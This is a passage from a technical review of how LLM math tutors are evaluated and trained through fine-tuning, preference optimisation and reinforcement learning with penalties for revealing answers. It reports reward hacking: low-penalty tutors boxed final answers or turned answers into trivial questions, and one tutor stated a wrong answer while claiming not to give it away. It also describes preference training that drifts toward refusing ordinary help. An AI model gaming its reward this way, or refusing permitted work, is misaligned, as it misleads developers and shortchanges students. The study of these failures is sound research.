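The BEA 2025 shared task, a competition to build automatic judges, used four of these checks but not the one for revealing the answer. Teams had to label replies "Yes", "To some extent" or "No" for identifying the mistake, locating it, providing guidance and making the next action clear (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*).

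A tutor that follows a strict help ladder can lose marks on a test that scores how well a reply locates the student's mistake. "You forgot to multiply the −2 by 3" locates it exactly, while "What does the 3 multiply?" might earn only "To some extent", even though the question is the better first hint for many students. Before adopting a benchmark, a developer should use its rules to mark a few ideal replies from each rung and see which ones lose marks.

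*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,490 examples from high-school and Advanced Placement courses. Expert tutors wrote a separate marking scheme for each example, so the criteria can fit the student and the problem. According to the summary on the *TutorBench* leaderboard, every frontier model in the study met fewer than 60% of the criteria for guiding students, diagnosing their difficulties and supporting their reasoning.

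*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) examines ways a tutor can harm learning in mathematics, physics and chemistry. In one example, a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. A safe tutor suggests substituting 2 to check, while an unsafe one replies that x is 5 and shows the working. The benchmark has 3,135 single questions with an added line that invites bad tutoring, such as a request for a shortcut. It also has 2,820 longer conversations in which the student starts with a legitimate problem and gradually steers the tutor towards a failure.

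Across 11 models, the average rate of pedagogical failures was 17.7% on the single questions and 77.8% in the conversations. This is a strong reason to test whole dialogues, although these conversations were designed to escalate, so length alone can't explain the increase. Since all the questions are designed to provoke bad tutoring, a developer also needs a set of ordinary requests to measure over-blocking.

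### How well LLM judges agree with teachers

Most of these scores come from LLM judges, which are much better at some tasks than others, as the best results in the BEA competition show. Macro F1 gives each of the three labels equal weight, so a judge can't score well by ignoring the rare ones.

| What the judge had to assess | Best macro F1 | Best accuracy | Accuracy from always giving the commonest label |
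|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the mistake | 0.72 | 88% | 74% |
| Making the next action clear | 0.71 | 76% | 49% |
| Locating the mistake | 0.60 | 77% | 58% |
| Providing guidance | 0.58 | 71% | 53% |

Guidance, the quality closest to graduated help, was the hardest to judge. The competing systems also mislabelled 37% of the human experts' replies, compared with 20% of GPT-4's. A judge that often mislabels expert replies may give a tutor lower scores as its teaching becomes more like an expert's.

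Training a judge for the task can help, but the rewards need to be chosen carefully. In *bea-jh at BEA 2025 Shared Task*, Roh and Bang (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model that won the contest for judging the next action and outperformed GPT-4.1. When they gave smaller penalties for near misses, their models learned to play safe by labelling most replies "To some extent".

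Newer judges still detect over-help unreliably. Zhang and colleagues compared several models' verdicts on human tutors with teachers' verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 was very good at recognising support (an F1 score of 0.93) but weaker on challenge (0.64) and over-help (0.70). It caught 68% of the moments where at least one teacher had noted over-help, and 72% of the moments it flagged were ones a teacher had noted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags were about as accurate, but it caught only 36% of the moments teachers had noted. It must therefore have flagged about half as many moments as Claude in the same transcripts, which would make the same tutors appear to over-help about half as often.

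The teachers didn't always agree either. When more than one commented on whether a moment called for support, they were unanimous 68% of the time. For challenge, they were unanimous 63% of the time. Some of a judge's apparent errors are therefore cases on which teachers disagree.

Specific criteria seem to make judging easier. Scale Labs, which runs the TutorBench leaderboard, checked its judge on 250 examples. The judge's agreement with human raters was 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 between humans. The judge that Niousha and colleagues used for broader teaching qualities did worse on the same comparison.

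Using several judges doesn't remove the need for a threshold. In Kadir's test, a majority of the panel saw a leak in 30% of the 599 unfiltered replies, but at least one judge saw a leak in 65%. After the strict filter had brought the majority figure to zero, at least one judge still saw a leak in about 40% of the replies.

Simple rules are more consistent. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt and colleagues compared AI and human tutors by searching transcripts for patterns such as a tutor message of at least 140 words that contains a solution or calculation cue. Anyone can rerun this rule and get the same count, but it would miss a tutor that just writes "x = 9".

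A developer can first ask two teachers to label a few hundred replies from every rung, then use rules for the obvious cases and a judge for the rest. The developer should count the judge's misses separately for leaks, over-help and refusals, because good overall accuracy can hide a failure on one of them. The final test should also use a different judge from the one that supplies rewards during training. Adak and colleagues warn that once a measure becomes a training target, a tutor can improve its score without teaching any better.

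### How few studies measure learning

Even a perfect judge could show only that a tutor behaves as its designer intended. Adak and colleagues rank evidence on five levels by how strong a claim about learners it supports. They applied this evidence ladder to 88 studies of tutoring with language models.

| Level | Strongest evidence in the study | Studies at this level | Studies at this level or above |
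|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A component or single reply works | 12 | 88 |
| 2 | The teaching is of good quality | 49 | 76 |
| 3 | Later behavior or success on the task | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | Learning gains in real students | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | Transfer to new material, or retention after a delay | 1 | 1 |

Leak rate, ceiling compliance, over-help and over-blocking belong on the first two levels. A simulated student's solve-rate gain can reach the third level at most, because the fourth requires real learners.

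The levels rank claims, so a careful study at level 2 may be better research than a weak one at level 4. Many of the 88 studies set out to test a judge or a simulated student and never claimed to improve learning. But few of the studies closer to such a claim measured learning either. Of the 62 with an explicit teaching policy, only 10 measured what people learned. Of the 34 that reported any later result for the learner or the task, 10 measured learning, and just one tested transfer or delayed retention by the review's strict standard. The review stops at the end of August 2026, so it doesn't include *StudentBench*, which measured learning gains in real students.

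## Fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues and on ranked replies

With tests in place, a developer can check whether training works better than a good prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on tutoring dialogues and preference optimisation on pairs of replies are simpler to run than reinforcement learning because they use text that the developer prepares in advance.

### From a dialogue to training examples

Each of the tutor's messages becomes one training example. *ConvoLearn* (Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam, 2026) split up dialogues in which a teacher and a student each wrote ten messages. The model had to predict each teacher message from everything that came before it. In the algebra exercise, the first example would contain the equation and the student's line 3x − 2 = 12 + x, and the reply to predict would be "What does the 3 multiply?" The next example would add the student's answer, and the reply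 to predict would be the next hint.

The training program measures the model's error with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_t$ is the next word or word fragment of the tutor's reply, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before it. If the model gives the words of a three-word reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30. Training lowers the loss by making the tutor's words more probable. The loss doesn't measure how well a reply teaches, so a model can reach a low loss by reproducing the encouraging phrases that fill most replies and still give away the answer in the few words that matter.

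The student's messages belong in $x$, but the model shouldn't learn to produce them. Yuan, LaCroix and colleagues (2025), in *CoDAE*, found that when it did, their model sometimes wrote the student's next message instead of the tutor's. They fixed this by masking the student's messages, which means leaving them out of the loss.

Training a model on students' words can also make it less accurate. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to write the student's side of 648 biology dialogues and another copy to write the tutor's side. On a test of grade-school science reasoning, the original model scored 53%, the tutor copy 52% and the student copy 41%. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, the scores were 50%, 52% and 36%. When the models had to write their own answers to the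 truthfulness questions, the tutor copy scored lower than the original, but its drop was much smaller than the student copy's.

Adak and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that training on student–tutor dialogue harms factual accuracy. The comparison between the two copies supports the narrower conclusion that most of the harm came from imitating students' mistakes. Marking the start and end of each student message with special symbols recovered some of the lost accuracy. A developer who wants a simulated student should train it as a separate model.

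### Where the dialogues come from

Real tutoring sessions are the obvious source of training dialogues, but few are public. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) uses the largest public set, from the learning platform Eedi, in which trained tutors helped middle-school students with multiple-choice mathematics questions. Companies have far more data. Sharma and colleagues describe TeachLM, whose developers had over 100,000 hours of one-on-one tutoring to train on but haven't released it.

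Most open projects therefore use a language model for at least one side of the conversation. In *MathDial* (2023), human teachers tutored simulated students. *Intent Matters* (2025) explains that the teachers had to label each message as focusing the student, probing, telling or a generic remark before writing it. A developer could use those labels to limit how much telling the model imitates. SocraticLM, a mathematics tutor from 2024, was trained on dialogues in which language models played every role. Yuan and colleagues took real homework chats with a GPT-4 tutor, in which students often typed little more than "idk", and had another model rewrite the tutor's side.

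| Collection | Tutor's messages | Student's messages | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi chats | Trained tutors | Real students | 1,911 |
| MathDial | Human teachers | GPT-3.5 | About 2,850 |
| ConvoLearn | Certified teachers | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,134 |
| CoDAE | A Qwen model rewriting GPT-4's replies | Real students, plus messages the researchers added | 2,901 |
| SocraticLM | Language models | Language models | 35,000 |

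Replies written by human teachers aren't always good training examples. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the teachers' messages in MathDial. GPT-4o scored the model's replies from 1 to 10 against a list of teaching criteria, and the average fell from 7.20 before training to 4.73 after. The teachers' own messages scored 6.97. Many of them were short and told the student to try again, and the model learned to do the same. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's replies instead raised the score to 8.93, though GPT-4o may favour replies that sound like its own.

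#### Filtering

Sharma and colleagues started with 3,076 conversations and removed unfinished ones, which left 2,786. Their website had counted keystrokes, so they could also remove dialogues where a teacher had typed too little for the length of the messages, a sign of pasted AI text. This left 2,600 dialogues, and dropping duplicates, errors and unsafe content reduced them to 2,134. Two language models scored these for effectiveness and completeness, and the researchers trained only on the best 1,250.

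For graduated help, a developer should check each tutor message against the help ceiling for that turn, not just score the dialogue as a whole. A tutor might ask nine good questions and then write "so x = 9", and fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate all ten messages. If one message fails the check, the developer can mask it and keep the rest of the dialogue.

The developer also has to decide what information to include with each dialogue. *MUSE* (2026) tested tutors on programming exercises with several valid solutions and found that they often failed to build on the student's proposed approach. Fine-tuning on dialogues in which the tutor did this helped moderately. Giving the tutor a list of possible solutions, both in training and in use, made it better at moving students towards a more efficient solution.

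#### What the fine-tuned tutors could do

Sharma and colleagues had 31 teachers rate short dialogues without knowing which model had produced them. Their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 3.49 out of 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.56 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 3.82. That is a good result for a small model fine-tuned on 1,250 examples, although the larger models received only a brief instruction and the name of the teaching quality they should show. The dialogues lasted just four turns, too short to test whether the tutor would still hold back the answer when a student pressed for it. Sharma and colleagues warn that a model trained by imitation may learn what a teacher's moves look like without learning when to use them.

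To prepare their tutors for pressure, Yuan and colleagues added training examples in which students demanded the answer, said they didn't know, or made threats, each with a suitable reply written by hand. With all of these examples included, a Gemma model's rate of disclosing the answer fell from 10% to 6%, and a Qwen model's fell from 33% to 28%. Yuan and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent across most models, but a Llama model's rate rose from 19% to 51%, even though its prompt told it not to disclose answers. Because the same dataset can have opposite effects on two models of similar size, developers have to repeat the leak test after every training run.

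### Following the teacher's instructions

A model trained on one style of tutoring tends to use that style with everyone. Google's LearnLM team interviewed schools and education companies and concluded that no single style would suit them all, because the right behavior may differ between classrooms. *LearnLM* (2024) therefore describes training a model to follow whatever teaching approach a teacher or developer specifies.

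Each training conversation starts with a system instruction that describes the teaching in that conversation. For the bracket mistake, the instruction "Ask one question at a time and never write a step for the student" might come before the reply "What does the 3 multiply?" The instruction "Show the first step, then let the student continue" might come before a reply that expands the bracket. The model learns to connect each instruction with the kind of help that follows.

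This works only if the instructions are specific. If every dialogue began with "You are a good tutor", the instruction wouldn't help predict the reply, and the model would learn to ignore it. The LearnLM team found that vague instructions were counterproductive for this reason. A developer with a help ladder could state the maximum level of help in each example and include replies to the same student at several maximum levels.

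The team also used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters judged how well replies followed the instructions. Supervised fine-tuning improved instruction following somewhat, but reinforcement learning improved it significantly more because raters could notice subtle differences in how a model followed an instruction over a long conversation.

Google mixed the tutoring data into Gemini's general training instead of adding a separate stage at the end, which helps the model keep its other abilities. Because the tutoring behavior depends on an instruction, the same model can still answer an engineer directly.

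To test LearnLM, educators played students in 49 scenarios, and other experts compared the transcripts. The experts preferred LearnLM by 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on. These percentages are average strengths of preference on a seven-point scale, not shares of comparisons won. The experts judged the teaching, but the test didn't measure whether students learned.

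Google put some of these improvements into Gemini 2.0. *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025) reports educators' comments on Gemini 2.5 Pro and its rivals. One complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "simply gave the answers", while another found OpenAI's o3 intimidating compared with Gemini. The comments are selected and strongly favour Gemini, so they are better as illustrations than as evidence. Sharma and colleagues think LearnLM's training may explain why Gemini 2.0 Flash won their own comparison. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) points out that smaller developers can't easily copy the method because it needs large-scale human preference data and expert evaluators.

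Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues told every tutor they tested never to reveal the answer. An experimental LearnLM 2.0 model revealed it in 0.9% of dialogues, but the simulated student's solve rate rose by only 4.3 percentage points, compared with 11.3 points for an ordinary Qwen model that revealed answers much more often. The researchers suggest that LearnLM's training may penalise revealing answers too heavily. Their instruction could also be responsible, since it made no provision for a student who stayed stuck, and a tutor that follows instructions closely would keep withholding the answer.

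### What fine-tuning costs

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also measured the side effects of fine-tuning. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tutor a simulated student, used LLM judges to select acceptable dialogues, and fine-tuned the model on about 14,000 of them. The table compares the model before and after fine-tuning, and includes a model trained on ranked dialogues, a method explained below.

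| Measure | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Trained on ranked dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with a leak | 29.3% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Solve-rate gain, in percentage points | 11.3 | 8.9 | 16.4 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 86.8% | 79.5% | 87.0% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 75.4% | 66.0% | 76.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 77.9% | 79.3% | 78.0% |
| Judging whether a student's solution is correct (F1) | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
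| Locating a student's mistake (F1) | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Scaffolding replies that beat a human teacher's | 37% | 64% | 37% |

Fine-tuning on dialogues that the judges had accepted made the model leak answers more often, possibly because the training examples included only conversations that went well. In use, an early mistake can lead to a conversation unlike any of those examples. The judge that measured the leaks was also a different model from the one that had chosen the training dialogues, so it may have counted leaks in replies that the other would have accepted.

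Training on SocraticLM's 35,000 dialogues didn't prevent similar problems. In the same tests, a version built on a Qwen mathematics model leaked in 40.4% of dialogues. It also scored 4.9 points lower on GSM8K than the model it was built on.

The mathematics losses may be compatible with the finding by Sonkar and colleagues that training on tutors' words did little harm. The tests Sonkar and colleagues used were mostly multiple choice, and the fine-tuned Qwen model also held up on multiple-choice knowledge. It did worse on problems that need several steps of working, perhaps because tutoring examples teach a model to write a short question instead of a calculation. The fine-tuned model also became much worse at judging whether a student's solution was correct, which could lead a tutor to tell the student that 3x − 2 is right.

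Yet the fine-tuned model scored highest on scaffolding among all the trained versions, including those that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. On a harder set of conversations, one reinforcement-learning version beat it, 61% to 57%. The scaffolding test scores single replies, and fine-tuning taught the model to write replies that look like good hints, but not to withhold the solution for a whole dialogue.

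Mixing general examples into the training data, as Google did, is a sensible precaution against losing mathematical skill. The developer can also test the model on the same set of ordinary problems after each training run and stop when its scores start to fall.

### Learning from ranked replies

Supervised fine-tuning never shows a model what to avoid. Preference optimisation does, using pairs in which one reply wins. The most common version for tutors is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the pairs without first building a reward model. For a conversation $x$, a winning reply $w$ and a losing reply $l$, the loss is

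$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy made before training gives to the same reply. Reward models use the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ to turn a difference in scores into a probability. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point.

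Suppose the winner is the hint "What does the 3 multiply?" and the loser is the full solution. For simplicity, suppose also that the model has only three possible replies and starts with a 20% chance of giving the hint, 70% of giving the solution and 10% of refusing. At first, the model and the frozen copy give each reply the same probability, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69.

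Suppose training raises the chance of the hint to 89% and lowers that of the solution to 1%. The logarithms are then log(0.89/0.20) = 1.49 and log(0.01/0.70) = −4.25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference inside the brackets is 0.1 × (1.49 + 4.25) = 0.57. The function $\sigma$ turns this into 0.64, and the loss is 0.45. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same change would already have cut the loss to 0.06, so further training would change the model little. Scarlatos and colleagues chose 0.1 because they needed the model to change a lot from its starting point.

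#### Deciding which reply wins

In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and a weaker fine-tuned tutor reply to the same simulated biology students. Each tutor also had to classify the student's answer, name its own next action (such as giving a hint or the solution), and mark whether the current part of the problem was finished. When the two tutors disagreed on any of these, the researchers ranked GPT-4's reply above the other tutor's.

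After DPO, a Llama model's agreement with GPT-4's labels rose from 64% to 77%. With only supervised fine-tuning, agreement fell from 75% at the start of a conversation to 60% by the eighth round, while the versions trained on preferences stayed near 75%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4 about what to do, so they don't show whether a tutor that chooses "give a hint" then writes one that gives away the answer.

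A separate test measured each model's perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, on hints and on premature solutions. An untrained Mistral model scored 2.11 on hints and 2.06 on solutions, so the two were almost equally probable. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores to 2.06 and 5.51, and DPO then changed them to 1.86 and 5.49. Sonkar and colleagues present the test as strong evidence for preference training, but for this model fine-tuning had already produced most of the gap between hints and solutions.

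Scarlatos and colleagues ranked replies partly by what the student would probably do next. For each point in a MathDial conversation, they collected the human teacher's reply and three from language models of different quality. A second model predicted the probability $y$ that the student's next message would be correct. GPT-4o scored the teaching, and the researchers converted this to a value $r$ between 0 and 1. The combined score was

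$$s = wy + (1-w)r$$

with $w$ normally set to 0.5. Two replies formed a pair only if their scores differed by more than 0.1, which kept near-ties out of the training data.

One of their examples is about the profit on strawberries bought by the dozen and sold by the half dozen. GPT-4o's reply works out the cost and profit for half a dozen, then tells the student to recalculate the total. It gets a perfect teaching score but only a 0.59 chance of a correct response from the student, for a combined score of 0.795. The DPO-trained model's reply asks what 50 divided by 2 is. It also gets a perfect teaching score, with a 0.84 chance of a correct response, for a combined score of 0.92.

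The DPO reply gives away less of the profit calculation, but it still tells the student which operation to use and leaves only the arithmetic. A tutor can always make the student's next message more likely to be correct by asking an easier question. Scarlatos and colleagues use the teaching score to counter this, but their rule only prohibits revealing the final answer, so it would allow "You get 2x = 18, so what is x?"

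Across the test dialogues, DPO raised the predicted chance of a correct student response to 0.65, from 0.47 for the model it started from, and almost matched GPT-4o's teaching score. The same predictor had ranked the training pairs, so the model may have learned to write replies that the predictor scores highly. Two university students who compared 50 sets of replies also preferred the DPO model on average. But their rankings of which reply would help the student answer correctly barely agreed (a correlation of 0.06), and no real students used the tutor.

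This method uses only the student's next message. According to Adak and colleagues, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead simulate how the dialogue might continue after a reply and build the preferences from the outcome of the whole conversation. A hard question that the student gets wrong at first can then rank above an easy one if it leads to a better result later. Adak and colleagues note that scores for single replies are easy to train on but easy to exploit, while later outcomes are closer to measuring what the student learns but are noisier and depend on how realistic the simulated student is.

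#### Why ranking whole dialogues barely changed the tutor

The model in the table that learned from ranked dialogues was trained with a multi-turn version of DPO. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had their tutor hold eight conversations about each problem, then formed 36,000 pairs of conversations, preferring the one with the higher combined score for student success and teaching quality. The trained model still leaked the solution in 35.6% of dialogues, and most of its benchmark scores hardly changed.

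Training changed the model in very small steps because the learning rate, which sets their size, was a hundredth of the rate for the fine-tuned model. The small steps can't be the whole explanation, because Sonkar and colleagues got large improvements from DPO with a learning rate half as high and fewer steps.

The model that DPO starts from may matter more. Sonkar et al. and Scarlatos et al. both fine-tuned their models on good replies before applying DPO, and Scarlatos et al. found that this worked much better than starting from the ordinary model. The multi-turn tutor seems to have skipped that stage. Its feedback was also coarse, with one judgment covering up to eight tutor messages. If a preferred dialogue contained seven good questions and one message that leaked the answer, training made the leak more likely too.

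The ranking may even have encouraged leaks. When two dialogues were equally acceptable as teaching, or equally unacceptable, the one with the more successful student ranked higher, and a student succeeds more often after seeing the solution. That would explain why the leak rate and the solve-rate gain both rose. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. They argue more generally that a tutor should train on its current conversations, because fixed examples don't include the mistakes it makes as it changes. Their reinforcement-learning tutors trained this way, and most leaked far less.

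### Writing pairs that also discourage refusals

If a full solution is the loser in every pair, the model can reduce its loss by refusing to help. The DPO loss depends only on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's, so it doesn't matter where the probability taken from the loser goes. The table again uses the model with three possible replies, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Model | Hint | Full solution | Refusal | Loss when the hint beats the solution | Loss when the hint beats the refusal |
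|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mostly gives hints | 89% | 1% | 10% | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Mostly refuses | 20% | 1% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The model that mostly refuses does almost as well on pairs of hints and solutions as the model that mostly gives hints. Adding pairs in which a hint is ranked above a refusal shows the difference between the models, because the refusing model's loss on those pairs is higher than it was before training.

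The pairs should also teach the tutor when a hint is the wrong reply:

| Situation | Winning reply | Losing reply |
|---|---|---|
| The student writes 3x − 2 = 12 + x and asks for help | "What does the 3 multiply?" | "3x − 6 = 12 + x, so 2x = 18 and x = 9." |
| The same message | "What does the 3 multiply?" | "I can't help with homework." |
| The student has made two real attempts since that question | "4(y − 1) = 5 + y becomes 4y − 4 = 5 + y. Try yours the same way." | "What does the 3 multiply?" |
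| The student has solved the equation and asks if 9 is right | "Yes. Both sides come to 21." | "What do you think?" |
| An engineer asks for x, with no tutoring instruction | "x = 9", with short working | "What could you do first?" |

The first two pairs have the same conversation and the same preferred reply, so the model can't satisfy both by always withholding or always answering. The third trains it to give more help after real attempts, and the last two train it to answer a direct question when appropriate.

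The preferred replies need to vary in form. If they are all short and end in a question mark, the model may learn to write short questions whatever the student needs. Some of the rejected replies should be warm, polite refusals, so that the model doesn't learn that only rude refusals are wrong.

Developers will probably have to write their own pairs in which the losing reply is a refusal. Sonkar and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a weaker tutor, and Scarlatos and colleagues compared replies from teachers and models that were all trying to help. A bare refusal would score poorly on the teaching criteria Scarlatos and colleagues used, which include whether a reply helps the student move forward. But a model can learn from the pairs that refusals are worse only if some of the losing replies are refusals.

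Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single replies labelled good or bad, so a developer can also use records of real refusals that aren't paired with better replies. A teacher could mark a refusal as unhelpful without writing the hint that should have replaced it. Sonkar and colleagues found that KTO did slightly better than DPO once they had tuned $\beta$ for each method. On the Llama model, KTO reached 78.1% agreement with GPT-4's labels, compared with 77.3% for DPO.

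## Reinforcement learning that rewards solving and penalises giving the answer away

In reinforcement learning, the tutor learns from its own conversations with a simulated student instead of from text prepared in advance. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues built one such system, now known as TutorRL, and later projects have reused much of its design.

### One conversation and its reward

The tutor starts as an ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The student is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which training does not change. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues chose 10,000 mathematics problems that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time. On average, the student solved 25% of them alone. The tutor, which had no reference solution, solved only 66%.

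In a randomly chosen half of the problems, the student opens with an attempt, and in the rest the tutor opens by asking for one. The conversation lasts up to 16 turns in total, though the tutor can end it sooner. The student then attempts the same problem eight times with the whole conversation in its input, and a program checks the answers. The share of correct answers is $r_{\text{sol}}$.

An LLM judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then reads the conversation with two sets of instructions. The first asks whether the tutor gave away the answer or solved key steps without involving the student. The second asks whether the tutor's messages were short, respectful and natural, and left most of the talking to the student. The judge answers each question twice. If all four verdicts accept the conversation, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The full reward is

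$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\lambda$$

An accepted conversation therefore earns $r_{\text{sol}}$, and a rejected one earns $r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda$. The developer chooses the penalty $\lambda$.

Suppose one tutor solves 3(x − 2) = 12 + x for the student, who then gets 6 of 8 attempts right. The reward is 0.75 − $\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for giving the answer away. Another tutor asks what the 3 multiplies and leaves the rest to the student, who gets 3 of 8 right, for a reward of 0.375. Without the penalty, giving the answer away would earn twice as much as guiding the student, and guiding earns more only when $\lambda$ is greater than 0.375.

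The threshold varies from problem to problem. If the student succeeds 8 times after a leak and once after guidance, $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.875. Only a penalty above 1 guarantees that every accepted conversation scores higher than every rejected one. Leaking raises the success rate so much because the student can copy the tutor's working during the test, which is why Macina and colleagues later redesigned the test.

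### Comparing eight conversations about one problem

A reward of 0.375 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. TutorRL therefore uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares conversations about the same problem. The tutor holds eight of them, and each gets a score called its advantage. *UCO* (2025), which trains a tutor in a similar way, gives the formula:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

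Here $R_i$ is the reward for conversation $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tutor's words in that conversation, but not the student's, more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

If all eight conversations earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the tutor learns nothing from the problem. This is a good reason to leave out problems that the student never solves or almost always solves.

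In the made-up group below, the tutor leaks in four conversations, guides the student well in two, and guides the student badly in two.

| Conversation | Correct attempts afterwards | Advantage when λ = 0 | Advantage when λ = 0.75 | Advantage when λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak (four) | 6 of 8 | +0.73 | −0.73 | −0.95 |
| Good guidance (two) | 5 of 8 | +0.24 | +1.70 | +1.38 |
| Poor guidance (two) | 1 of 8 | −1.70 | −0.24 | +0.53 |

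Without a penalty, training mainly encourages leaks. With a penalty of 0.75, it encourages only the good guidance. With a penalty of 1.5, leaks lower the average reward so much that even the poor guidance scores above it, so training makes the poor guidance more common too. A very large penalty can therefore reduce leaks but also weaken the pressure to teach well.

GRPO gives every tutor message in a conversation the same advantage, so one leaked answer also counts against the good questions in that conversation, as it does with ranked dialogues. This effect should partly even out over many conversations, since good questions also appear in the successful ones. *UCO* scores the student's understanding after every turn but adds these scores into one total before comparing conversations, so it still rewards or penalises each conversation as a whole.

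Each training run covered about a fifth of the problems, or roughly 16,000 conversations. It took two days on four A100 graphics processors and cost about $400, so a developer can afford to try several penalties.

### What the trained tutors did

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 new problems. A judge from a different model family, Gemma, looked for leaks.

| Tutor | Solve-rate gain, in percentage points | Dialogues with a leak |
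|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained on the judges' verdicts alone | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, prompted | 4.3 | 0.9% |

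After training without a penalty, the tutor gave the answer away in nine out of ten dialogues, despite an instruction in its prompt not to. A penalty of 0.5 prevented most of these leaks but reduced the solve-rate gain by about 5 points. The tutor trained only on the judges' verdicts leaked little, but it helped the student less than the untrained model did.

The leak rate doesn't fall steadily as the penalty rises. It increases from 10.6% to 18.4% between penalties of 0.75 and 1.0, which is too much to be sampling error on 500 problems. The tutor trained with a penalty of 1.25 also beats the one trained with 1.0 on both measures. Differences between training runs are a likely cause, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues warn that simulated conversations add variance and can make training unstable. They report only one result per penalty, so readers can't separate the effect of the penalty from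 chance. A developer should train several tutors at each setting and use the tests for leaks and refusals to choose between them.

At least 15.8 points of the $\lambda$ = 1.5 tutor's 21.2-point gain came from dialogues where the judge detected no leak. Leaks would explain only 5.4 points even if every one had turned certain failure into certain success.

Reinforcement learning seems to damage mathematical skill less than fine-tuning does, but the damage isn't always small. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues claim that their tutors keep their ability, based on a version trained with a fixed reward of −1 for every rejected conversation. That version lost 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH500. On the problem-solving task in MathTutorBench, however, the $\lambda$ = 0.75 tutor scored 79%, down from 87% before training and close to the fine-tuned model's 77%.

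### Shortcuts and a wrong answer

When the penalty was low or absent, the tutors learned easy ways to raise the student's score. In one dialogue, the tutor trained without a penalty worked through every case of a difficult equation in its first message and put the final answer in a box. Other tutors turned part of the answer into a question, such as "2+3=?", which the student could answer correctly even though the tutor had done the work.

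A larger penalty didn't always stop this. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a dialogue by the $\lambda$ = 0.75 tutor as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key instead of the squaring key and gets 9. The original number must be 81, so the correct result is 81², or 6,561. The tutor tells the student that the original number is 9² and asks what that is. It then says that the correct answer is 81, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks the student for the answer. The student says 81, and the tutor congratulates it.

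The tutor gave away a wrong answer. The paper's example of bad tutoring on the same problem is a DeepSeek model that reached 6,561 but did all the work itself.

Neither set of instructions for the judge includes a check on whether the tutor's statements are true, so an error can lower the reward only by making the student fail. If a tutor leads the student to the wrong answer in all eight attempts and the judge accepts the conversation, the reward is 0. When $\lambda$ is 0.75, a tutor that leaks the correct answer also gets 0 if the student then succeeds in six of the eight attempts. Developers who copy this method should add a check for factual mistakes.

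The simulated student was also unusually cooperative. Its prompt said that a test would follow and that working with the teacher was in its interest. A tutor trained with this student gets little practice at resisting students who plead for the answer.

### When the penalty leaves too little help

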